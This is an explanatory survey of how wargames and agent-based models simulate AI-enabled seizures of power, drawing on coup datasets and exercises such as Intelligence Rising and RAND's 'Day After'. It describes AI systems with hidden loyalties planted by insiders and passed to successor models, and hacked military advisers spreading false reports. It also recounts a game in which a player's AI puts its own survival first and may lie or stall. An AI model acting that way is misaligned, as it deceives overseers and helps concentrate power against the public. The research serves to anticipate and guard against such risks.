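# Wargames and Agent-Based Simulations of AI-Driven Seizures of Power

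## What is being simulated, and by what methods?

Researchers use two methods to simulate a kind of seizure of power that has not yet happened, in which a small group takes control of a state and relies on advanced AI for work that once needed many willing people. In a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based wargame, people play the parts of governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems, and argue and bargain as a scenario unfolds. In an agent-based model, a computer program tracks many simple simulated people, each with a rule for when to obey and when to stop obeying, and their combined choices determine what happens to the government.

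Few published wargames or agent-based simulations focus on AI-driven seizures of power. Much of the evidence comes from exercises about races to build advanced AI, exercises about threats to democracy, and models of revolt that do not include AI. How much of this evidence applies to AI-driven seizures depends on who is seizing what, and from whom.

### Coups and self-coups

Political scientists have never fully agreed on what a coup is. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares fourteen earlier datasets that differed over who could carry out a coup and against whom. It defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to remove the sitting chief executive. This excludes a general bluntly advising a prime minister to resign, as one did in Thailand in 2008, because that breaks no law. It also excludes the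 Tanzanian army driving Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, because that was a foreign invasion. Iran in 1953 counts despite the CIA's help, because Iranians carried out the overthrow. Plots that are never acted on don't count, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression.

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials deposed President Mikhail Gorbachev, but their attempt collapsed within three days. Powell and Thyne count it as a failure because they require plotters to hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They still update their list of coups and use the same rule.

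In a self-coup, the chief executive is the one who breaks the law. On 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced that he was "temporarily dissolving" Congress and reorganising the judiciary, and on his orders the army drove a tank to the steps of Congress. The self-coup succeeded, and Peru had a new constitution the following year. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 events of this type from their list of candidate coups because nobody in them was trying to unseat the leader. Even a very thorough record of coups can therefore contain no self-coups.

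Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, define a self-coup as a chief executive's effort to keep or expand power by interfering with another branch of government or shutting it down. They argue that the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 was a failed example. They also reworked a dataset of 943 coups and self-coups, found 31 self-coups, and concluded that military backing separates successful self-coups from failed ones. Leaders of dictatorships succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts, while presidents of democracies succeeded in only 2 of 7. Seven is a very small sample, and the counts are uncertain. Researchers who compile a different dataset report in the Milwaukee Independent that there have been 46 self-coups since 1945 by democratically elected leaders alone, over half of them aimed at a legislature or judiciary. They include President Yoon Suk Yeol's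 2024 declaration of martial law in South Korea, against an opposition-led legislature.

If Pion-Berlin and colleagues are right about the military, a leader who wants to close a legislature needs other people to go along with it. Advanced AI matters here because it might remove that need.

### What AI would change

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI systems for work that once needed many cooperating people. The term is defined by the means used, so it covers both coups and self-coups. It also covers a company executive who takes over a state from outside, which Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup would exclude.

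*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, is the central statement of the idea. It begins with the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. This dependence spreads power through a society even if its constitution does not. If AI systems could do all of that work, rulers would no longer depend on people who could refuse.

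The AI in these scenarios surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers. One estimate is that the largest AI company will have enough computing power for around 10²³ arithmetic operations per second by 2030, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. On these figures, the company could run roughly a million to ten billion human-equivalent workers, provided that its software is as efficient as a brain.

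Davidson and colleagues describe three resulting risk factors. One is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a single leader, in the sense that they put that person's orders ahead of anything else. The researchers don't expect this by default, since armies and governments will face pressure to buy systems that follow the law, but they worry that it could happen through confusion and haste. In one of their invented scenarios, a government buys military robots during a crisis, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

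Another is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution while it works for someone else. An executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this. The executive could have the company's AI systems build the loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on in turn until a compromised system was deployed in an army. Davidson and colleagues concede that in 2025 this would have been very hard to do unnoticed, but they expect it to become easier as AI systems take over AI research and fewer humans watch the process.

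The remaining factor, exclusive access, does not depend on the army having robots. A handful of people might have far stronger AI than everyone else, because few organisations can afford to build the best systems and because the builders use them privately for months before release. They could use it to hack military systems or to get better political advice than their opponents. The factors also reinforce each other. A head of state with private access to a superb AI adviser could ask it which of the army's AI systems would go along with a coup, and knowing this in advance would make the attempt much less risky.

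Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 soldiers were enough to overthrow the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten were enough in Ghana in 1981. This complicates the simplest version of their argument. If ten people can do it, a shortage of participants was never the main obstacle. Most coups must instead be prevented by the other units that might intervene and the plotters' guess about whether they will. Davidson and colleagues answer that control over part of an automated army could also keep the rest of it from intervening, but this shifts the question from how many people a plotter needs to how many would stand in the way.

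The argument also depends on whether the AI systems would obey. A security robot that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a stronger check on a leader than a frightened conscript. Davidson and colleagues recommend building systems to refuse such orders, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and barring any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. They have doubts about hard cases such as a constitutional crisis, in which the authorities disagree about what the law is, an AI system may know less about the situation than a human officer would, and a leader with good AI advice can look for a legal argument that gets an order through.

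All of this is reasoning, illustrated with short invented stories. In each story, a judge, a general or a company lawyer could have acted differently at certain points. Simulations are a way to test what people might do at those points.

### One order, played by people

Suppose a head of government has lost her majority, and the legislature will vote tomorrow on removing her. An AI security system controls the building's cameras, electronic locks and a few patrol robots. The private company that supplied it trained it to obey both the law and the head of government. She orders it to lock the doors and keep the members out. This is an AI-enabled self-coup, because without AI she would have needed police officers willing to block them.

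A tabletop exercise begins with a written scenario. A facilitator reads it aloud to participants playing the leader, the head of the army, the chief executive of the AI company and the president of the highest court. Someone may also play the security system. The players then decide how to act.

Adjudication is the step that determines what happens when players attempt something. It can follow a written rule, the facilitator's judgement or dice. The general might ask whether the army has received any orders. It hasn't, and she may decide to wait, which helps the leader. The judge rules that the doors must open. The chief executive asks whether the company can switch the system off remotely. The scenario may not cover this, in which case the facilitator has to decide on the spot. If the facilitator decides that the shutdown works on a roll of eight or more with two dice, the company has 15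 chances in 36 of succeeding.

The group plays on until the legislature meets, or doesn't. One complete playing is a run. Another group with the same scenario could finish somewhere else entirely, perhaps because their general picked up the telephone. What a run gives researchers is a chain of decisions with the reasons behind them, including moves that nobody had thought of beforehand. The remote switch-off is that sort of move. (Actual exercises differ a good deal in how many rounds they have and how strictly their rules bind the facilitator.)

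When the judge orders the doors open, the facilitator must decide whether the security system treats her ruling or the leader's order as the law, unless a player has the system's part. If the facilitator says it obeys the leader, the self-coup is well on its way because of what the facilitator believes about AI.

### The same order, on a computer

An agent-based model replaces the conversation with simple rules. It might start an hour later, when a crowd is gathering and the leader needs the police and the army to hold the streets. Each of, say, 5,000 simulated officers obeys until the share of colleagues who have refused passes a certain threshold, then refuses too. Thresholds vary, so some officers refuse as soon as a few colleagues do, while others obey until almost everyone else has refused.

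Officers defect when they stop serving the leader. One defection may have no effect, or it may lead a colleague with a low threshold to defect, and the two together may lead several more to follow, with each defection making the next more likely. Whether this cascade happens depends on how thresholds are distributed across the force, and small changes in that distribution can change the outcome. Any collapse results from the officers reacting to each other and is not written into the program.

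The parameters are the numbers the modeller fixes before starting: how many officers there are, how their thresholds vary, how many colleagues each can see, and what share of the posts AI systems fill. The computer can then repeat the same night a thousand times with fresh random draws, and the modeller can count how often the leader survives, change one parameter, and run it all again. No group of players could repeat a game that many times. But the program contains only the choices its author gave it, so a simulated officer won't ask about a remote switch-off unless the author included that option.

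In an agent-based model, the programmer also assumes whether the AI system obeys, but does so earlier, when writing the code. A programmer who fills a fifth of the posts with machines that never defect has assumed the open loyalty that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Hidden loyalty is easy to stage in a wargame, where the facilitator can slip a private note to whoever plays the AI system. In a program, it might be a group of officers that changes sides at a set time. Exclusive access to AI is much harder to represent in a program whose officers only obey or refuse. A modeller could let the leader see which officers are wavering, but the advantage of better advice is easier to show in a wargame, where people are trying to outwit each other.

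### AI already in the ranks

The locked legislature is imaginary, but government offices and armed forces already use AI. On 31 August 2026 Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. The next day Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* the rollout of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that already offered Google's Gemini. By late September the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to a senior official cited by Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

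The AI systems on GenAI.mil are language models, which produce text, and approval for unclassified work gives them far less power than control of robots or door locks would. The closest match among Davidson and colleagues' scenarios is one in which a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses and make it tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from more than one provider as one safeguard, and GenAI.mil offers products from several companies. The military in their scenario also had several providers, but nearly everyone used the same adviser because it was better than the rest.

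## What could a simulation show that records of past coups cannot?

People have seized power in many states without AI, and political scientists have kept careful records of these seizures. Wargames and agent-based models have to offer something these records don't, because the records have the advantage of describing real events.

### What one coup looks like as data

The final version of Powell and Thyne's dataset has seven columns: a country, its numerical code, the year, month and day, a source, and one digit for the outcome. A 1 means the attempt failed, and a 2 means it passed the seven-day test for success.

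Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier datasets into 2,141 candidate events and checked 1,259 of them against news archives and other sources. About 810 failed the check. Of these, 171 left no evidence that anything had happened, 167 involved no open attempt (mostly plots and rumours), 153 were fighting by rebels, and 139 were too vague to identify, for example because the earlier dataset gave only a year for a country that had several coups that year. Their final dataset has 457 attempts in 94 countries from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

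The list has since grown. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successful coups in it from 1950 to 2024, and the news site NoonPost reports 492 attempts in total, 220 of them in Africa. Coup attempts have become rarer since the 1960s, but about half still succeed.

A recent entry in Powell and Thyne's coup dataset shows how little each row records. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital fought for several hours against forces loyal to the military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, before the defence ministry announced that it had regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Powell and Thyne added the event the same day, promised to fill in the outcome within a week, and warned that substantial revisions to the data would follow. allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) reports that Russian paramilitaries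 helped the loyalists, which may well have decided the outcome, but the dataset has no column for such help.

### From a list to a probability

To get a probability out of the list, researchers spread the events over a grid with one row for every country in every year. Most rows have no coup in them. Each row also gets some of the country's traits, such as its income per head, its growth, how long the regime has lasted and how democratic it is. Researchers often take these from the year before, so that the coup can't have caused them. A common type of statistical model, the probit, then multiplies each trait by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

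Pr(attempt) = Φ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the traits, the β's are their weights, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the weighted total. A computer searches for the weights that make the actual record most probable.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses an equation of this form as one part of a larger model. It takes its coups from the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, a bigger list than Powell and Thyne's, and covers 10,764 country-years from 1950 to 2021, about 8 percent of them with a coup. Income per head grew by 1.9 percent on average in years without a coup and shrank by 2.1 percent in years with a successful one. By the paper's estimates, doubling a country's income per head, with nothing else changed, would lower its chance of a coup attempt from 8 percent to about 6 percent.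 Each passing decade lowers the risk by roughly the same amount, for reasons that none of the traits capture.

This is a yearly risk for a certain kind of country, and it doesn't describe how a coup would unfold. Failure can mean prison, exile or death, and *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters therefore don't move without some assurance of success. That would explain why more than 12,000 country-years contain only 491 attempts. It would also mean that the success rate of one half comes from plots that somebody already expected to work, so it might not apply if AI tempted people to try plots they would once have dropped.

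### What the records leave out

None of these datasets has a column for AI. If one did, every entry would be zero, and nobody can estimate the effect of a trait that never varies. The zeros would be reassuring if armies had fielded robot battalions for thirty years without incident, but they have not. A tabletop exercise can show one way a seizure of power might unfold that the players found believable enough to act out. An agent-based model can show how a mechanism works, for instance whether a cascade still starts when some posts never defect. It also gives the frequency of an outcome across runs, but that frequency is a real-world probability only if the thresholds and other parameters are right.

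Plots that people considered and then dropped are also missing from the records, although many must have happened. Powell and Thyne excluded an alleged plot from October 2000, for which the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers, and it is unclear whether the officers would ever have tried anything. Other researchers do include plots. The Cline Center lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It includes 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, code discovered and alleged plots separately, and admit that their coverage of both is questionable. Even recent events are hard to classify. The Cline Center reclassified a December 2022 case in Brazil from an attempt to a conspiracy, and in February 2026 it replaced a new release after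 a week because it had wrongly labelled one event a conspiracy.

Records of past coups include only the plots that somebody noticed. A general who considers a coup and decides against it does not appear in any dataset. When a player in a wargame does the same, the facilitator can write down which moves the players raised and why they gave them up. These notes provide a list of options and reasons, but they don't show how common any option would be. Agent-based models also count the runs in which a few officers waver and nothing follows, so the modeller can see how often this happens in the model.

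Records of past coups also mostly omit who hesitated during an attempt and why, although researchers now record more than a single digit for each one. Albrecht and colleagues compiled a dataset for 1950 to 2017 with finer detail on who carries out coups. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) covers who led them. Most leaders were soldiers, a few were civilians, and high-ranking officers led more often than any other group. But the people who decide the outcome may be neither leaders nor participants. Powell and Thyne mention that Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in 1962 because he couldn't win support throughout the military. If the reasons of the officers who refused him survive anywhere, they are in memoirs and court files, written when everyone involved had a motive to present themselves as loyal.

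A wargame can record players' reasons as they make decisions, although they risk nothing by giving them. For example, the player commanding the army might stay neutral because nobody will tell her who is winning. An agent-based model can then test this possible mechanism by simulating how far such waiting would spread through a force of 5,000.

Simulations can also explore what would have happened had one thing been different. Niger's attempt took place once, with the Russians present. A wargame facilitator can run the scenario with the paramilitaries and again without them, but the two groups of players may behave differently just because they are different people, and it would take many runs to find out. Agent-based models suit this question much better. The modeller can keep every random draw the same, remove one unit, and see whether the government still stands. Over many runs, this gives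 the difference in how often the government survives with and without that unit. That answer is much more precise than a wargame could give, but it is only as trustworthy as the model's rules.

The records also have no place for companies or AI systems as actors. Because they count only state insiders, Powell and Thyne removed 18 candidate events in which foreign governments or mercenaries did the work. The Cline Center casts its net wider, and notes what type of actor began each event and whether a foreign government was involved, though not which one. A software company that declined to restore a defence ministry's service on the critical night would appear in neither. Exercises can supply a list of things such a company might do, and this may be their most useful product of all, given that nobody has a stock of precedents to consult. In an agent-based model, the author would have to invent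 a rule for the company first. (All of this is what the two methods could supply in principle, and how much they deliver is a separate matter.)

### Counterfactuals without players or programs

Someone who works with coup data could accept most of this and still dispute the part about counterfactuals. Working out what would have happened requires an explicit theory of how plotters decide, but one can fit that theory to the records without players or simulated officers. Baker and colleagues set out to do this.

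Their theory is a global game, a model of many people deciding at the same moment whether to join something that works only if enough others join. If everyone knew exactly how strong the regime was, the theory would often allow either everybody or nobody to join, depending on what they expected the others to do. A global game removes this ambiguity by giving each person a slightly different and slightly wrong impression of the regime's strength. Baker and colleagues call the participants citizens, but say they could equally be officers or politicians.

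There are three quantities to estimate. The benefit, b, is what participants gain if the coup succeeds, as a multiple of what they lose if it fails. The strength of the regime, θ, is the share of potential participants who must join to overthrow it. A regime with θ below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everyone does. The noise, σ, is how far individual impressions of θ stray from its true value.

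A participant who thinks that the coup has a chance P of succeeding should join if P × b is more than (1 − P) × 1, which means if P is more than 1/(1 + b). With b at 3, a one-in-four chance is enough. Now let the noise shrink almost to nothing. A person who is exactly undecided then knows the regime's strength nearly perfectly, but has no idea whether the others are a shade more optimistic or a shade less, so every share of joiners between none and all looks equally likely. The chance that this share reaches θ is therefore 1 − θ. Setting that equal to 1/(1 + b) gives the strongest regime that a coup can topple:

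θ* = b / (1 + b)

If plotters stand to gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, they can overthrow any regime that takes up to half of them to bring down. That share rises to three quarters if they stand to gain three times as much as they would lose.

The three quantities can be separated because each is matched to a different feature of the records. Baker and colleagues assume that an attempt occurs exactly when b is above zero, so the pattern of years with and without attempts determines the benefits. The wins and losses among the attempts then determine the strength of the regimes. To estimate the noise, they need to know how many people took part. With perfect information, everyone would join the coups that win and nobody would join the ones that lose, so noise shows up as big coups that fail and small ones that succeed.

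No large dataset counts coup participants, so the study inferred participation from labels. It assumed that over 90 percent of potential participants had joined any coup labelled popular, and under 10 percent any coup labelled conspiratorial. Of 82 popular coups, 71 succeeded, while none of the 198 conspiratorial ones did. The Cline Center classifies each event as a realized coup, an unrealized coup or a conspiracy. If the conspiratorial coups are the events it classifies as conspiracies, as seems likely, none could have succeeded by definition, and the zero would not be evidence about small coups. The estimate of noise would then depend on the 11 popular coups that failed, only three of which are in the sample behind the main results.

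### What the estimates are worth

The benefit equation gives the firmest results. Coups are less attractive in countries that are richer, faster-growing and more democratic, and where the regime has lasted longer, while protests make them more attractive. Baker and colleagues estimated this equation from 5,076 country-years. For regime strength they could use only the 398 with a coup, and few of the results are clear. Strength rises with population growth, which is hard to interpret, and falls with coup-proofing, meaning the arrangements rulers make to protect themselves against their own forces. The estimated noise in people's private impressions of regime strength is about 1.75, on a scale where strength has a standard deviation of 1. Taken literally, this means that people deciding whether to join a coup give their private impression about a quarter of the weight and give the rest to what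 everybody already knows. The noise estimate also shifts when the cut-offs of 10 and 90 percent are changed, while the estimates for benefits and strength hold steady.

With these equations, Baker and colleagues could change one condition and recalculate the number and outcomes of past coups. If every country had scored one standard deviation higher on a standard index of democracy, there would have been about 370 coups instead of 398. Better information would have barely changed the number of coups or their success rate, but it would have cut the popular failures from three to about one. More coup-proofing would have produced 15 percent more successful coups.

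That last result implies that rulers would be safer if they dismantled their protections, which should worry anyone who wants to use the method for advice. Baker and colleagues don't believe this, and suggest instead that governments adopt coup-proofing when they are already in danger. The model can't separate the effect of coup-proofing from the effect of that danger, so its counterfactual for better-protected governments actually describes more frightened ones. An agent-based model would avoid this particular mistake because its author decides what a rival guard unit does, but it could easily contain others.

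The other weak point is the assumption that people attempt a coup whenever the benefits are positive, which means the odds of winning don't affect the decision to try. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* that plotters wait for some assurance of success. If that claim is right, a trait that deters plotters by making the regime look unbeatable will appear in the wrong equation, as a trait that makes power less worth having. The finding that democracy works through benefits and not through strength could be an example of this error.

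People may not think in the way a global game requires. Baker and colleagues report that laboratory experiments give the theory only limited support. In one of them, a simpler account, in which people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do, often fitted the behaviour better. This is one reason to use wargames with human players.

### Adding AI to the equations

AI can be added to this model with simple algebra. If machines obeying the plotters make up a share m of the force, and the humans decide as before, the strongest regime that a coup can topple becomes (b + m)/(1 + b). With b at 1 and a fifth of the force automated, this limit rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the same machines obey the government instead, the limit is (1 − m) × b/(1 + b), and it falls to 0.4. Records of past coups don't help to choose between these two cases, so the modeller has to assume one, just as the facilitator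 has to decide whether the locked doors open for the judge.

The machines in this version would change how many coups succeed but not how many people try, because attempts depend on the benefit alone. Davidson and colleagues worry, among other things, that a plotter with good AI advice would face less risk and so be readier to act. To include this effect, Baker and colleagues would have to let the odds of success affect the decision to attempt a coup. Attempts would then no longer reflect the benefit alone. Baker and colleagues would need a new trait that changes what plotters stand to gain without changing their chances, and such traits are hard to find.

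The model's treatment of information would also need to change. In the model, people make independent mistakes about the regime, so the mistakes largely cancel out across a big group. Officers who all consult the same AI adviser would make the same mistake together, and if someone had tampered with the adviser, the mistake would be deliberate. Everyone in the model also has information of the same quality, whereas exclusive access to AI means that one side knows more. A self-coup would need a different setup, because the leader starts out in control and the question is how many people will refuse to go along. The Cline Center definition that Baker and colleagues quote includes attacks on other branches of government, but participants in their game can only join an overthrow or stay at home.

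Theorists could make all of these changes without waiting for new events. But to estimate a weight for AI, they would need a fair number of coups, some successful and some failed, in countries that had automated their forces to different degrees.

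## How is a tabletop exercise on AI futures run?

A tabletop exercise can explore a coup in a country with an automated army before a real one happens. Its designers must decide how to adjudicate players' actions. Exercises differ most in this choice, and it largely determines whether any player could seize power if they wanted to.

Organisers have described how three exercises on advanced AI work. Intelligence Rising is about a race between governments and companies, the AI Futures Project's exercise starts just after a company has automated most of its programming, and RAND's "Day After" exercises are about a sudden national emergency. None of the three is about a coup.

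### The rules of Intelligence Rising

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". Avin then began running similar games with colleagues. Players chose their own roles and could take any action they liked, and the facilitator decided the outcome. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) concede in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that the results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked. They asked players to be realistic without being timid, and suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 percent likely.

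After about 30 events, the designers began to fix more of the game in advance, partly because the free-form games varied so much that it was hard to find patterns in them. They ran this version 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews those games.

Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play two states and two companies. The players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, assign them the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. The teams negotiate with each other, then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the moves at once.

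Each team gets two policy actions a turn, which can be anything the players think of, such as a treaty, a tax, a cyberattack or an invasion. At least one must be public, and the facilitator resolves any secret action privately. A government that uses its turn to deal with a trade dispute may have no action left for regulating AI.

The team must also assign its AI researchers, which the game calls talent, to projects on a technology tree, a chart of possible advances in which earlier ones unlock later ones. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and predicts how the world behaves, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complicated environments. Dice determine whether a project succeeds, and in the 2019 version a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had assigned. On the slides, for example, a team that develops a general language model gains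 a unit of talent. It can then build a text-completion product, worth a point of budget, or automated propaganda, worth a point of soft power.

Each team keeps four scores: soft power (influence over opinion, laws and events abroad), hard power (military force), cyber power (hacking and defence against it) and a budget, which pays for more of everything else. Teams draw on these scores to carry out their policy actions. The facilitator typically rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success, so three dice produce at least one success about 70 percent of the time.

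Every second turn, which is every four years of game time, dice determine the outcome of the US election, whatever the teams do. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told the news site Axios for *Seeing the future of AI* that who holds power in Washington tends to be among the biggest variables. The teams also share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10, and everyone loses if it reaches zero. It replaced an earlier "world chaos" score that Avin and colleagues had added to represent the side effects of AI, including the possibility that excitement about AI distracts governments from inequality or climate change.

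A team can win by getting one of its four scores three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. It can also win by safely developing one of the two technologies at the end of the tree. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an AI system that pursues goals of its own accord. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of more specialised systems that could together do as much. A team that develops either one must make a final safety roll. The teams' earlier safety measures improve the odds, but if the roll fails, every team loses, including those that tried to stop the project. For example, if the system is safe on seven faces of a ten-sided die, the leading team is taking a 30 percent chance that everyone loses.

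The rules also build in a political assumption. In the 2025 journal version of the study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead and cause problems for governments, unless governments act early. Many people would reasonably assume the same, but when a company outruns a government in the game, the design is part of the reason.

### One turn: the US nationalises a company

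Suppose the game is in its third turn. The dice have just put a new president in office, and the two people playing the United States suspect that Alphabet is well ahead and hiding it. During the negotiations they offer the company defence contracts in return for a look at its research, and its players politely decline. The US team decides to nationalise it. (The checks that follow are the game's own, but the scores and the other moves are invented.)

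The US team uses its public action to announce the nationalisation and its secret action to hack Alphabet's servers. Alphabet's players don't know about either, because all the teams commit at the same time. But they have noticed the political mood, so they use their public action to lobby Congress and their secret one to move their best researchers to London. All of their talent is secretly working on the last level of the technology tree.

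Gruetzemacher and colleagues list two dice checks for a nationalisation. The first tests the internal stability of the United States. If the facilitator gives the US team three dice and asks for at least one success, the team will pass about 70 percent of the time. The second is a contest of soft power between the government and the company. If the US has five points of soft power, Alphabet has three, and each side rolls one die per point, the US will get more successes in about 55 percent of contests and Alphabet in 19 percent, with ties in the other 26 percent.

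With these numbers, the US has a 38 percent chance of passing both checks if the company wins ties and a 57 percent chance if the government does. The US team would have to raise its soft power from five points to nine to gain as much. A facilitator ruling on a tie for the first time, with four teams waiting, could easily overlook how much the choice matters.

The facilitator then has to settle what the dice rolls leave open, such as whether lobbying Congress should give Alphabet an extra die, and whether the researchers got to London before the government took control of the company. If they did, the US may have nationalised little more than office buildings. If they didn't, the US now owns a nearly finished AGI project that its players had only suspected, and the facilitator must decide whether they learned of it from the hack in time. The Alphabet players also need something to do for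 the rest of the afternoon. They might carry on as reluctant civil servants, play a rival company, or join the US team.

According to the 2025 version of the study, facilitators handled nationalisations differently from one another. They also differed over how to determine whether an advanced AI system is safe. They shared lessons between games, which made their rulings more alike but their impressions less independent. Secret deals are harder to follow online, where many video chats and private messages run at once, and facilitators found it easier to keep track of the game world when everyone was in one room.

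Neither check concerns whether the nationalisation is legal, so a president who takes over Alphabet with an act of Congress would face the same two rolls as one who sends soldiers, unless the facilitator chose to treat them differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that ruling on such things in real time requires broad knowledge, including of advanced AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers. Their three facilitators trained in the philosophy of science, computer science and information systems. A game about seizing a state would benefit from adding someone who knows how courts, legislatures and armies behave when a president gives them a doubtful order.

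### An exercise with the AI at the table

Teams in Intelligence Rising acquire AI systems as cards, while in the exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, one player takes the role of the AI.

The exercise developed alongside *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project's written scenario of very fast AI progress, and earlier runs informed that scenario. The organisation's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI system that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy.

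Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes a run with a dozen people around a conference table. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable from round to round at the pace the scenario set. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a team that puts no talent into research makes no advances.

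Before play began, Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's goals. The exercise leaves these to chance so that players can't count on the AI having the goals its developers intended, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that. The roll went badly for the humans. Adler's character wasn't malicious, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

When a person plays the AI, the facilitator no longer has to decide how it behaves. The player has a motive and can agree, stall or lie when the president asks for something. The drawback, as Adler points out, is that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans than a person could.

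The facilitator still has to decide quickly what happens in the rest of the world. In the comments on a game designer's forum post, *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, someone who had played one of the AI Futures Project's games reported that it took more than six hours and that the facilitator's hurried, improvised rulings held it back. This is one player's complaint, but a dozen players, few written limits on what they can do and an AI that gets stronger every half hour would strain any facilitator.

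### Two hours in the Situation Room

RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government, took almost the opposite approach. Players in its "Day After" exercises talk a great deal and do almost nothing that needs adjudication. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, held over two months beginning in spring 2025.

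Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The players represent the interests of their assigned office, but they don't have to imitate whoever holds it. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, their imaginary staff offer them possible responses, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation.

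In the scenario that Smith and colleagues report on, a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls, and that they are now spreading around the world and taking over factories. The designers wrote this turn beforehand, so the committee's advice in the first week has no effect on who the attackers are.

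That makes the exercise easy to repeat. RAND could put the same two situations in front of former deputy secretaries, military officers and its own junior analysts. Notetakers recorded which judgements the players' advice depended on and what equipment or plans the players wished the government already had. RAND has since used the format heavily, and reports on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page that it has run hundreds of simulations.

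Because the second turn is fixed, the facilitator also cannot decide whether a plan works, and the exercise cannot show what would follow from it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish tabletop exercises from simpler "decision games", in which players respond to a prompt and explain their responses, and any outcomes are usually settled in advance. RAND calls its format a tabletop exercise, but by that distinction it is a borderline case.

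### What each format is for

A two-hour committee game can be useful without simulating the world, depending on its purpose. Bartels's (2020) review, as summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, sorts games for policymaking into four types by purpose. A system exploration game is used to draw out how experts think a problem works and might develop. An alternative conditions game puts players in situations that differ in some respect, to find out how the difference affects their decisions. An innovation game is used to find options that nobody had considered. An evaluation game is used to judge what players do against a standard for what they should do.

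RAND's exercise is mostly system exploration. Smith and colleagues want to know which questions officials would need to answer in a crisis and which factors matter most, and they chose a wide range of participants because nobody knows much about the subject yet. The exercise also involves some innovation, since players suggest new capabilities and plans. But they mostly say what they would like to have, and the exercise never tests whether those things would help.

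The AI Futures Project says that its exercise has informed its own thinking about how the arrival of AGI might go. This is system exploration again, with the organisers among the experts who are learning. Because dice set the AI's values, the exercise could serve as an alternative conditions game if the organisers ran it many times with similar players and compared the runs in which the AI was trustworthy with those in which it wasn't. But the players differ each time and the rules allow almost anything, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the AI's values from that of who was playing the president.

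Intelligence Rising doesn't fit Bartels's categories very well, because they are for games that collect information and it was designed mainly to teach. CSER's stated aims for the game include making radical change from AI feel more plausible to policymakers and students, and studying how they think about it. Players can do nearly anything, so the designers also use the game to explore possible futures. What they have learned comes mostly from the recollections of facilitators, who had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

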